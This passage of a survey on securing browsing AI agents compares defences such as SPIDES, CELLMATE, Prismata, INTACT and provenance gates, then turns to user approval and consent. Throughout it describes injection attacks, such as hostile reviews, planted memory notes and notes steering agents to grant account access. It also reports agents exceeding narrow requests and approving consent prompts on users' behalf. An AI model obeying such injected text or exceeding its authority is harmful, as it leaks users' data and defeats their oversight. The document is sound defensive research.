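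However, attackers can also write text to mislead the model that assigns the labels. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks. The most successful raised the leak rate only slightly and needed many more attempts, but stronger attacks may exist.

In the main tests, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero. The agent's scores on four sets of ordinary tasks fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer. The extra model calls also cost money.

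#### Where origins are too coarse

Data's origin is a poor guide to whether it is private. In one MicroNet attack, a direct message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Both were on the same site, so SOPGuard showed no permission prompt, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. However, SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs of a harmless task in which the agent had to carry a product name between a deals site and a shopping search engine to check a discount.

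The lists of permitted origins that Parker described for Chrome's agent have a similar limit. They could stop the agent from sending the traveller's emails to an unrelated site, but would not by themselves stop it from pasting them into the hotel's reply box, because the booking requires access to both the email site and the hotel's site.

Chrome's agent also hides embedded frames whose origins are unrelated to the task. Iqbal points out that this doesn't stop content that another company's script writes directly into a page, because the browser treats that content as the site's own. If the hotel displays its reviews this way, they pass the origin check.

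Iqbal examined the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites to see how common this is. The browser's standard attribution missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed, and 86% of the pages contained at least one such element. These figures indicate how much content an origin check could miss, but they don't measure how often an attack on Chrome would succeed.

### Labelling data by source and destination

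Information-flow control means labelling data by its source and using ordinary code to enforce where data with each label may go. FIDES (2025) applied it to agents whose tools return labelled results, such as emails whose headers show the sender and recipients. SPIDES, a later system that shares four authors with FIDES, adapts the idea to web pages.

SPIDES gives each part of a page two labels. The integrity label states whether the content is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and the operators of those sites put the labels in their HTML. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public. The hotel example might have these labels:

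| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Room price and booking button | Trusted | Anyone |
| Guest review | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Dates in the traveller's sent message | Trusted | The traveller and the mail site |

The software also keeps a label for the planner's context window, which starts as trusted and public. Let *I* be the integrity of a new piece of content and *R* its permitted readers, and let *I*(ctx) and *R*(ctx) be the same labels for the context. The software replaces the new piece with a placeholder if

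(*I*(ctx) = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*(ctx) ⊄ *R*

The first condition hides the review. The second hides the dates because only the traveller and the mail site may read them, while anyone may read what is currently in the context.

The planner can pass a placeholder to a reader model or use it in an action. It can also reveal the placeholder's content, but this changes the context's label for the rest of the task. If the planner reveals untrusted text, the context becomes untrusted. If it reveals private text, the context's set of permitted readers shrinks from *R*(ctx) to *R*(ctx) ∩ *R*, leaving only readers permitted by both labels.

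Before each action, the software applies one or both of two rules. The trusted-action rule requires the context and the action's inputs to contain nothing untrusted. The permitted-flow rule requires that the destination site be allowed to read everything private in them. Opening a page, clicking or submitting a form on a trusted site must satisfy the trusted-action rule, because the user may be logged in there. Filling in a field without submitting it must satisfy only one of the two rules. If an action doesn't meet these requirements, the software asks the user.

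#### Where the flow stops

Suppose the agent leaves the reviews hidden because it does not need them. It opens the mailbox, finds the sent message and puts the placeholder for the dates into the hotel's form. This breaks the permitted-flow rule, because the hotel is not a permitted reader of the dates. But the trusted-action rule holds, because no stranger's text has influenced the agent, so the software lets the booking go ahead without asking.

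If the agent reveals the hostile review first, its context becomes untrusted. Opening the mailbox would then break the trusted-action rule, so the software stops the agent before it reads any mail. If the agent revealed the emails before the review, it would need approval to type them into the hotel's reply box, because the hotel is not a permitted reader and the context is no longer trusted.

SPIDES can therefore tell the booking from the theft, even though both move data from the mail site to the hotel. If the labels are correct, this protection does not depend on which model runs the agent.

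#### How the designs compared

MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need data to cross between sites, and 56 attacks. To test the designs rather than the models' own resistance, the researchers had the test software replace the planner's choice with the attacker's actions whenever a hostile instruction reached the planner. The ranges below cover five models, and some ranges combine published results for separate groups of tasks or attacks.

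| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.2–91.1% | 57.5–95.7% | None |
| SOPGuard | 58.2–93.2% | 53.2–73.2% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 42.9–67.5% | 4.6–6.8% | None |
| SPIDES | 67.1–86.1% | 0% | 1.84 |

SOPGuard did badly because many of the attacks stayed within one site or triggered an action such as a purchase, which it was not built to stop. SPIDES stopped every attack but needed more approvals. Model fees per task roughly doubled, from $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence to $0.37 to $1.42.

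SPIDES completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent with three of the models, but more with Claude Opus 5.5. This was partly because the model provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks involving login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that material from the planner.

The figure of zero depends on two favourable conditions. The simulated user approved every harmless request and refused every one that an attacker had influenced, which a busy person might not do. The researchers also labelled the trusted sites themselves, whereas operators of real sites would have to add labels and keep them up to date. Unlabelled content on a trusted site counts as trusted and public, so if a hotel forgot to label its reviews, the planner would treat them as the hotel's own text.

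SPIDES also cannot always tell apart recipients on the same site, such as a colleague and a stranger who use the same mail service. It does not check whether a fact is true. The reader's answer can go into the agent's report to the user, so a fake review could still convince the traveller that a noisy hotel is quiet.

### Restricting the requests an agent can send

Some designs label data and track those labels as the data moves through the agent. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a website, regardless of what led the agent to make them.

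The design restricts requests because restrictions on clicks and navigation are easy to get around. In a preliminary experiment, an agent that was blocked from navigating directly to Hacker News still reached it by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. A request also often has a fixed meaning, whereas the meaning of a click depends on the page. On GitLab, for example, a request to one particular address always adds a login key to the user's account.

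The website's developer publishes an agent sitemap, a list of the site's requests and what each one does. The developer also writes possible policies, such as allowing purchases only below a set amount. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the policies that fit it. A browser extension then blocks any request those policies do not allow.

For the hotel booking, suitable policies would let the agent search for rooms, book one and read mail, but not reply to reviews. The hostile review might still cause the agent to write a reply and click the button to post it, but the extension would block the request.

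Meng and colleagues report that CELLMATE blocked attacks from WASP, a benchmark that hides instructions in forum comments and software bug reports. CELLMATE added 7.25% to 15% to the waiting time. The best models selected the right policies with more than 94% accuracy. A wrong choice can stop the task if the policy is too strict, or allow requests the task does not need if it is too loose.

CELLMATE deliberately does not track whether hostile text influenced a permitted request. If a fake review persuades the agent to book the most expensive room, the booking still goes through unless the policy limits the price. The design also requires a sitemap for each website. Meng and colleagues expect developers or their security teams to write these, much as they already publish files that list which pages search engines should visit.

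### Removing the parts of a page a task does not need

Prismata works without labels or sitemaps from the website. Villa and Tan use language models to infer who wrote each part of a page and whether the task needs it, but limit what those models can see.

A web page is a tree of nested elements. A booking button might sit inside a room listing, which sits inside the main section of the page. Prismata uses this structure as follows:

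1. A model reads only the user's request and decides which kinds of content the task needs. The content may come from the site's developer, its users, sellers it hosts or outside parties such as advertisers.
2. For every button, link and field, a model sees the request and the chain of elements that contains that item. It decides whether the task needs the item.
3. Another check works down the tree and decides who wrote each part before it sees what is inside. At a heading such as "Guest reviews", it labels everything below as user content without reading it. Trust can only decrease further down.
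4. Ordinary code removes or disables whatever the earlier steps have ruled out, and rejects any attempt to use it.

The agent sees reviews only if the traveller's task needs them. Even then, it can read them but cannot click anything inside them, including the reply button. The hostile review also cannot influence the decision about the booking button, because the review and the button are in different branches of the tree.

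The weak point is hostile text on the path to a button, with no heading or other clue before it. Villa and Tan checked for this in 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real websites. Only 1,086 contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those, about 0.1% of the total, had no earlier clue. Language models identified the untrusted content, so any mistakes they made affect these counts.

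In tests with three kinds of pop-up attack, the agent clicked or used the hostile content in 85.5% of runs without Prismata and 0.7% with it. During the attacks, Prismata raised the share of user tasks completed from 4.5% to 23.0%. With no attack, it lowered that share from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine completed tasks.

Attacks revised to get past Prismata also failed, but this test used only 20 tasks. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 20 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% for each kind of attack. Prismata raised model fees by 47%, from $1.105 to $1.623 for 20 tasks, even though it reuses earlier decisions about similar pages.

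Prismata has no confidentiality labels, so it does not track private text that the agent enters in a permitted field. It also does not cover instructions hidden in images. Villa and Tan treat fake reviews as out of scope when the task requires reading reviews, because choosing a hotel based on its reviews, for example, is what the user asked for.

### Deciding about one element at a time

Prismata still shows one model everything left on the page, so hostile text that its labels miss can influence every later choice. Iqbal's system, INTACT, prevents this by having the model decide about each element separately.

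INTACT relies on the web's own semantics, the rules for what each kind of element can do, such as that a link can open a page but a paragraph cannot. It records what each element can do and which company's scripts created or changed it. The model then receives one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the steps chosen so far, which contains no text from other elements. Ordinary code allows an action only if the element supports it, and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party.

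In the hotel example, the model reads the hostile review only when choosing an action for the page element that contains it. Even if the model tries to follow the review's instructions, it can act only on that element, which is a paragraph with nothing to click.

Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real web pages, using a model he had told to obey injected instructions. A conventional planner, which saw the whole page, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a proposed step, which the user would have had to approve before it took effect. Nearly all of these attacks used the attacker's own button or text field to lure the model. A model that sees only a button marked "Continue" can mistake it for the next step of a form.

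The extra calls raised the median planning time to 83 seconds, from 2.5 seconds with the conventional planner, although Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel could reduce it to 12.5 seconds. The median cost per task roughly doubled but stayed below half a cent.

The effect on usefulness is less certain, because Iqbal compared the plans without carrying them out. He reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, meaning that a model acting as judge approved only the conventional plan. The same judge rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones, and reached no verdict on about a third of each. The true share of disrupted tasks may therefore be higher than 3.7%.

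A more basic limitation is that INTACT does not carry text from one element to another. In the hotel booking, this means it cannot leak the traveller's emails, but it also cannot copy the dates from the mailbox into the booking form. The traveller would have to include the dates in the request. INTACT cannot find the cheapest room either, because that requires comparing prices in different parts of the page.

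INTACT also trusts whatever the website's own server delivers. It would recognise a review that another company's script had added, but would treat a review stored by the hotel as the hotel's own content. If the hotel let guests post links, the agent could click one without asking.

### Keeping the source attached to a memory

Most of these designs work within a single task. INTACT covers one page at a time, CELLMATE handles one user request, and none of MicroNet's attacks goes through long-term memory. To stop a delayed-trigger attack, a label has to stay attached to content for as long as the agent keeps that content.

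Maloyan and Namiot designed such a check, called a provenance gate, for the always-on agent OpenClaw. Suppose the agent reads the hotel page on Monday and saves a hostile note telling it to send copies of future bookings to a certain address. On Thursday, the traveller asks the agent to email an itinerary to a colleague, and it loads the note.

When text first arrives, the software records its source, written τ. It also keeps an accumulated set of sources, Π, for everything the agent derives from that text. If the agent produces something new from the pieces *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the result receives all their sources:

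Π(*f*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(*b*ᵢ) ∪ Π(*b*ᵢ))

Here *f* is whatever the agent did with the pieces, such as summarising them, so a summary of the hotel page is still labelled with the hotel page as a source. The software also labels the model's own output, so rewording the note does not remove the label.

Before the agent sends a message, changes a schedule or takes another consequential action *a*, the gate collects the sources of everything that may have influenced it. If *T* is the set of sources the owner trusts, the main rule is:

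allow *a* only if Π(*a*) ⊆ *T*, or if the owner has approved *a*

On Thursday, the note brings the hotel page into Π(*a*), so the gate stops the email. The owner can approve it through a channel the model cannot use. The approval covers only that exact action and works once, so an attacker cannot reuse it for a different recipient.

Some memories have no recorded source, for example because an older program saved only a summary. The gate denies any action influenced by information without a recorded source. SPIDES does the opposite for unlabelled content on trusted sites. Denying by default is safer against a poisoned memory, but it also blocks actions based on useful notes that have no recorded source.

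Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate never allows an action that breaks this rule if seven assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the software intercepts every route by which text enters, leaves or changes the agent's stored data. Their prototype covers five of the ten interception points. It passed 42 software tests and blocked the "health check" attack in a simulation, but they have not yet measured its effect on real attacks, task success or cost.

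Researchers tested whether a written warning would be enough. The model received the stored note with OpenClaw's usual security warning about outside content, and the owner asked it to set up the health check. In 19 of 20 runs, the model created a scheduled job that reported to the attacker's address.

The gate would probably require many approvals, because it treats everything that has entered the context window during the session as a possible influence. Once the agent has read a stranger's web page, every later email or purchase in that session needs approval, even if it is unrelated to the page. Wang and colleagues rejected this mechanical rule because of its false alarms. Their alternative lets a model judge which sources matter, but hostile text may influence that judgement. SPIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the context until the planner needs it.

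Content can also be false even when its source label is correct. If a trusted colleague forwards the wrong account number for the hotel deposit, the gate allows the payment because all the sources are trusted.

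## Permissions and approval: what the user has agreed to

Several designs that restrict an agent leave difficult cases to the user. SOPGuard shows a pop-up, the provenance gate waits for the owner, and SPIDES stopped every attack in its tests with the help of a simulated user who never approved a wrong request. Real users do approve wrong requests, and it is often unclear what they have agreed to.

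### Access, authority, approval and consent

Suppose a user tells an agent to "deal with my unread email". Discussions of what the user has allowed often mix up four things.

| Term | Meaning | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the agent is able to do | Read, send and delete any message, change settings, open login codes from other services |
| Authority | What the user meant to let it do | Probably answer routine messages and clear out newsletters |
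| Approval | The user's "yes" to a single action | A click to send one reply |
| Informed consent | Agreement by someone who understands the action and its likely effects | The user knows who will receive the reply and what is attached |

In an attack, an agent can have access, and even the user's approval, without informed consent. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, an email tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an attacker. The agent has access because the mailbox is open, but it has no authority to send the documents because the user wanted help only with their email. Suppose the browser shows a confirmation box, and the user clicks "yes" because the recipient's name resembles their accountant's. The agent now has approval, but the user hasn't given informed consent because they misunderstood where the documents were going.

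Browsers can restrict an agent's access and record the user's approvals. Determining what the user has authorized is harder, because users rarely specify it fully. Even with no attacker involved, a request to "deal with" something leaves unclear whether the agent may accept a meeting, cancel a subscription or pay an invoice.

### Why permissions for apps and sites fit agents badly

Phone apps ask for permissions either at installation or when they first need something, such as the camera. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither method suits agents. Asking at installation works only if the developer knows in advance what the program will need, and an agent finds that out as it goes. If it is handling unread messages, one may require the calendar, another a passport number and a third a hotel login. Asking each time works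 for an app that uses a few resources, but an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request.

Permissions that cover a whole website are too coarse. A user who gives an agent access to their webmail so it can read messages has usually also allowed it to send them.

Developers cannot write one permission rule that suits every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that allows an agent to send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate someone who books through a small specialist agency, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport.

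More frequent prompts don't help much, because people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

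These figures come from programmers, and Anthropic published them to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. But 62% of users of the real tool had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones, although they can also reject a plan because it is poor.

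### Predicting what a user would allow

If people can't answer every prompt carefully, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. To test this idea, Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant decided which data the assistant could share in 20 situations, such as booking travel or filing taxes. The options were to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share. In five of the situations, the assistant also requested data it did not need.

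The participants tended to share too much. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive data, and often withheld their Social Security number even when the task required it.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these decisions. It combined two sources of evidence: the user's own earlier answers, which a language model used as examples, and the answers of people with similar preferences. Its accuracy was as follows:

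| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All decisions, with the user's history | 85.1% |
| The 25.9% of decisions where the model was most confident | 94.4% |
| All decisions, with no history for that user | 66.9% |
| All decisions, with history from one to four earlier requests | 77.7% |

Users chose to share in 69% of the 7,563 decisions in the data, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time. That is slightly better than the model did with no history, but the program would also have overridden every refusal. With full history, the model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused.

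The test also left out every case in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again next time, so it covered only decisions on which people had a settled view. Those are probably the easiest to predict. The model did worst on some of the data that matters most for a browser agent, such as payment details, where it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused to share what users would have shared.

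Predicting that a user would agree to a request does not mean the user has agreed to it. If people share too much, an accurate model of their choices will also share too much, and they will never see requests they might have refused. Past decisions may also not fit new circumstances. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with simulated users in which an assistant turned a single decision into a general rule that did not always suit later cases. An attacker could also try to make a harmful request resemble one that the user normally grants.

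Wu and colleagues accept part of this. They present the model as a proof of concept and suggest automating only the confident predictions, while letting users correct and revoke them. That is reasonable for low-risk data such as film preferences, where an error does little harm. But at the confidence level they report, the user would still have to answer about three quarters of the requests. The model also predicts only whether to share data, not whether to send an email or make a payment.

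### When the agent clicks "approve"

All of this assumes that the question reaches the user, but on the web an agent can answer questions that a site meant for a person. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa et al., 2026) tested six models on imitation websites with cookie banners. When the agents responded to the banner and had no privacy instructions, they accepted cookies in 84.5% of trials. When the user had told them to deny all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4%.

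When instructed to deny consent, Claude Sonnet 4 still accepted in 1.8% of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 46.7%. The models accepted most often when the banner had no button for declining. Saito and colleagues doubt that an agent's click meets the European requirement that consent be specific and informed, but a tracking company's software will usually treat it as valid consent.

Granting access to an account matters more than accepting cookies. Many services let users connect an outside application to their account, and show a consent screen where the user can approve or refuse. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on another page could lead an agent to approve such a request in the user's place.

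The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 in a browser that a test server treated as logged in. In one scenario, the user asked only for a page summary. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish setting up a billing system but didn't say where the billing data should go. In both, a page the agent had to read contained a short note from a third party that steered the agent towards granting access. The agent either approved an outside application or registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

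Without a defence, the agents granted the access in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the hostile one, they never attempted it in 92 runs, so the hostile note was the cause. In this test at least, a narrow request gave no protection, because the user asked for a summary and the agents also approved an application the user had never mentioned.

One of the two remedies Hossen tried was an instruction telling the model that only the user's request could authorise a grant of access. With this instruction, 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still worked, but only 1 of 10 worked on another version of the pages, whose wording and labels made the situation more obvious. A developer who had tested only the more obvious version would have thought the instruction worked well.

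The other remedy was a check at the service. Before the agent started, the test system recorded the application and account, or the address, that the user had named. The service then rejected anything else. In all 70 runs with this check, the agents were still deceived and sent the request, but the service rejected it. When the user had named the application or address, the action went through in all 73 runs.

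The check also caught attempts to approve the wrong account in a test where the user named one account and the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 made this mistake in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the difference and never tried to approve the request.

These results show that the check works if the list is correct, but producing a correct list is the hard part. Hossen's software recognised only the two forms of request used in the experiment. A user who says "deal with my unread email" names no application or address, so the service would refuse every grant, including one the user wanted. A real service would also need to know that an agent was using the account, and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. The attack rates may not apply elsewhere, since the main test used one hostile note per scenario and a service that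 did not ask for a password before approval. In a smaller test on the more obvious pages, a less direct note succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5.

In 49 of the 53 attempts where the agent was blocked from approving an application, its final report still advised the user to approve it. A user who trusts that report may click the button themselves, and the service would have no reason to refuse. Hossen therefore recommends that users get the decision directly from the service rather than from the agent's summary.

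### Making the prompt match the action

Even when the user does see a prompt, the agent may have written it. A hijacked agent can then describe a harmful action as a harmless one. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing protection consent integrity and defines it by four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent produces the description from the action itself.
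2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether the action is irreversible.
3. The user sees and answers it through a channel that the agent cannot alter or answer.
4. Only the action that the user approved can run.

For a browser payment, the prompt would have to show the amount and recipient in the request the browser is about to send. If the agent changed the recipient after the user clicked, the approval would no longer apply. The agents in Hossen's test would fail the third condition because they could press the approval button themselves.

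Weng's work concerns coding agents, and the prototype does not implement the trusted channel or ensure that every action passes through the check. Still, its tests show how hard the second condition is to meet. The prototype allowed 10.0% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary system tools without a warning. It also labelled 87.0% of 28,798 example normal commands as impossible to inspect, and each of these would require a prompt. Trusting more tools would reduce the prompts but let more attacks through. Websites have a similar problem because a request may mean little to anyone except the site's developer. Descriptions like those in CELLMATE's sitemaps could help.

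Consent integrity ensures that the approval prompt is accurate, but the user may still not understand it. An accurate prompt can also leave out the history that makes an action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the report contains the full data.

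Hossain and colleagues showed such requests to 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
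| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With more information, people clearly gave fewer harmful approvals, but they took about twice as long. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helps. The adjusted estimate is a 7.9-percentage-point reduction in harmful approvals compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

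Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and the test conditions favoured them. Reviewing requests was their only task, they saw just 12, and half were harmful. Someone who sees one harmful request among hundreds of ordinary ones is likely to do worse, as Anthropic's testers did.

### How a delayed trigger defeats earlier approval

A delayed-trigger attack does the most damage to the approval process when the agent asks only once, at the start of the task, to avoid wearing people out with frequent prompts. In the earlier hotel example, an agent saved a hostile note on Monday telling it to copy future bookings to an attacker. Suppose that on Thursday the user asks it to deal with their unread email and allows it to send replies without checking with them first. One message is from a colleague who wants the hotel booking. The agent loads the note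 and sends the reply with a copy to the attacker.

The user did approve a kind of action, sending replies, and this reply falls within that approval. But the planted note influenced which reply the agent sent, and the user could not have taken the note into account on Thursday because they did not know it existed.

Approvals can also go out of date without an attacker. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. For example, a user might approve an email to a mailing list, and someone might add an outsider to the list before the agent sends the email. The same command would then also send it to the outsider. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security flaws that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts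 it was based on had changed.

Both papers recommend that approval cover the actual effect of an action. In the Thursday example, a prompt just before sending would list the attacker's address among the recipients, and an attentive user could stop it. To protect against a planted false fact, such as a wrong account number, the prompt would also have to show that the number came from a stranger's web page on Monday.

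Hossain and colleagues' interface is meant to show that kind of connection, but it did not help with the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a link across several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the statement of combined effect and 7 of 30 with the plain log. Those steps all belonged to one task, whereas a delayed trigger may involve a page from a different week.

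People look critically at a plan, but they see it before the agent acts on the planted content. A prompt for each action comes at the right moment, but by then many people have stopped reading the prompts. One compromise is for the user to approve specific limits at the start, such as named recipients and a maximum price, and for the browser to ask again only when an action falls outside them. Ordinary code could check each action against those limits, much as Hossen's service did, and a hostile memory could not change them. However, Hossen did not test attacks that cross sessions, and the limits would not catch an action that was based on a false fact but stayed within them.

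Users also need a way to withdraw permission. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that when a user reopened an old session in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the agent still had that session's file permissions. They found no setting in the app to revoke these permissions. Only 6 of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

### Permission files published by websites

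Website owners also have views on what agents should do on their sites. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that each site publish a small file, `agent-permissions.json`, which an agent reads before using the site. It resembles `robots.txt`, which sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages not to crawl.

The proposed file can contain rules that specify whether an agent may take an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on particular elements of a page. A rule can also limit how often an agent may act or require a person to confirm the action. For example, an airline could let agents check seats but require the traveller to confirm before payment. The file can also contain broader guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on unsolicited messages, and direct agents to a programming interface they should use instead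 of the page.

Browser software can enforce the precise rules by checking each click before it happens, but the guidelines depend on how the model interprets them. Nothing forces an agent to read the file. Marro and colleagues leave enforcement to each site and expect well-known products to comply because sites could block those that don't.

A manifest of this kind records what the site permits, not what the user wants. An honest hotel's file could make an agent ask before posting a public reply, which would interrupt an attack through a guest review. But a malicious site can permit everything. It could also put hostile instructions in the guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text. The proposal helps cooperative sites and agents avoid mistakes, but the file cannot show that the user has agreed to anything.

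### What users and organisations can do now

In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to limit the agent's access to accounts, check confirmation requests carefully and give specific instructions. Atlas has since closed, but users of other products can take the same precautions, though the evidence supports some more than others.

Working logged out is the strongest of these measures, because a deceived agent then has no access to the user's accounts. It suits tasks such as comparing hotels on public pages, but not checking unread email, which requires an account. A separate browser with its own cookies is a compromise, provided that the user logs in only to the sites a task requires and logs out afterwards.

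Restricting which sites an agent may use, as Comet's site list does, can keep it out of the user's bank account and password manager during an unrelated task. This doesn't stop an attack that stays within a permitted site, such as an email that gets the agent to forward other emails.

Confirmation before a purchase or message is worth keeping, particularly if requests are rare and show the actual recipient, amount and attachments. The experiments with human reviewers suggest that it should not be the only barrier. Products also don't always ask for confirmation when users expect it. Michael and Roesner found that Anthropic's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had selected "Needs approval". At that time, ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary chat required.

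Specific instructions are sensible but weak on their own. OpenAI warns against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", and says that narrower ones make attacks harder without eliminating them. A user could instead ask the agent to list unread messages from colleagues and draft replies without sending them, which makes it easier to notice when the agent does more than it was asked. But an agent with access to the account can still send email, and the agents in Hossen's test exceeded a request that was just as narrow. The instruction is much more useful when the product enforces it, for example by removing the agent's ability to send.

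In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers entirely. According to Snow's *AI web browsers are here. They're not safe*, Gartner warned that the default settings favoured convenience over security and exposed companies to prompt injection and data leaks. It also worried that employees would have agents complete their mandatory security training. Snow adds that the usual remedy, constant human oversight, removes the main reason to use such a browser, which is to do something else while it works.

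The advice makes sense for a company that cannot control which accounts an agent enters, because one employee's session may expose customers and colleagues who never agreed to the risk. It is less convincing as a permanent rule for every task, because an agent that reads public pages in a separate browser with no company logins puts much less at risk than one that works in an employee's mailbox. A ban on particular browsers can miss agents that run elsewhere, such as OpenAI's Dots, so a company that wants to keep agents out of its systems also has to control logins from devices other than its own.

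## Can browsing agents be fully protected? The argument examined

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Seven months later, under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded in Anthropic's browser test of that model.

The case for OpenAI's view rests on four premises:

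1. A useful browsing agent must read text written by strangers.
2. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream, and no known training method separates them with certainty.
3. The agent acts with the user's authority.
4. Attackers can retry and adapt.

The conclusion is that some attacks will succeed and do harm.

This doesn't quite follow. Even if nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, attackers may never find text that deceives it. The argument also requires that each attempt have some chance of success, *p*, that defenders cannot reduce to zero. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. If *p* is one in 10,000, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance within about 30,000.

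The evidence for this extra assumption is the poor record of defences against adaptive attackers. The argument is therefore a prediction from experience rather than a proof, and each of its premises can be challenged.

### Reading strangers' text

Some tasks don't require an agent to read anything written by strangers. For example, an agent could file an expense claim on an employer's internal site, and a browser could restrict the agent to such sites. But most sites that people trust also publish other people's words, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. OpenAI describes the places where its agent might encounter hostile instructions as "effectively unbounded", and its examples include attachments, shared documents and calendar invitations.

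A better objection is that the model that reads the text does not have to choose the actions, as in the dual LLM pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a booking assistant. The assistant makes a fixed plan from the user's request alone, and a separate model with no tools rates each hotel. A hotel description containing an instruction to book the expensive suite cannot change the plan, although it might give the hotel an undeservedly high rating.

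But an agent often cannot plan its clicks on a website it has not seen, so the premise holds for open-ended browsing, though not for many narrow tasks.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C argued on the centre's behalf that prompt injection could be worse than SQL injection.

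SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on unprotected databases. It took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults, and the attack is now rare. David C points out that databases enforce a distinction between instructions and data that language models do not make, and that training, detection and marking untrusted text are all attempts to add it. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software, this time with no complete fix to adopt afterwards.

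One objection is that this argument describes only today's models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, wrote that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in the general case, although defenders are getting much better at specific cases. A reader replied that the paper Schneier cited was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader has a point, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are also pessimistic only about agents and defences that rely on "the current class of language models".

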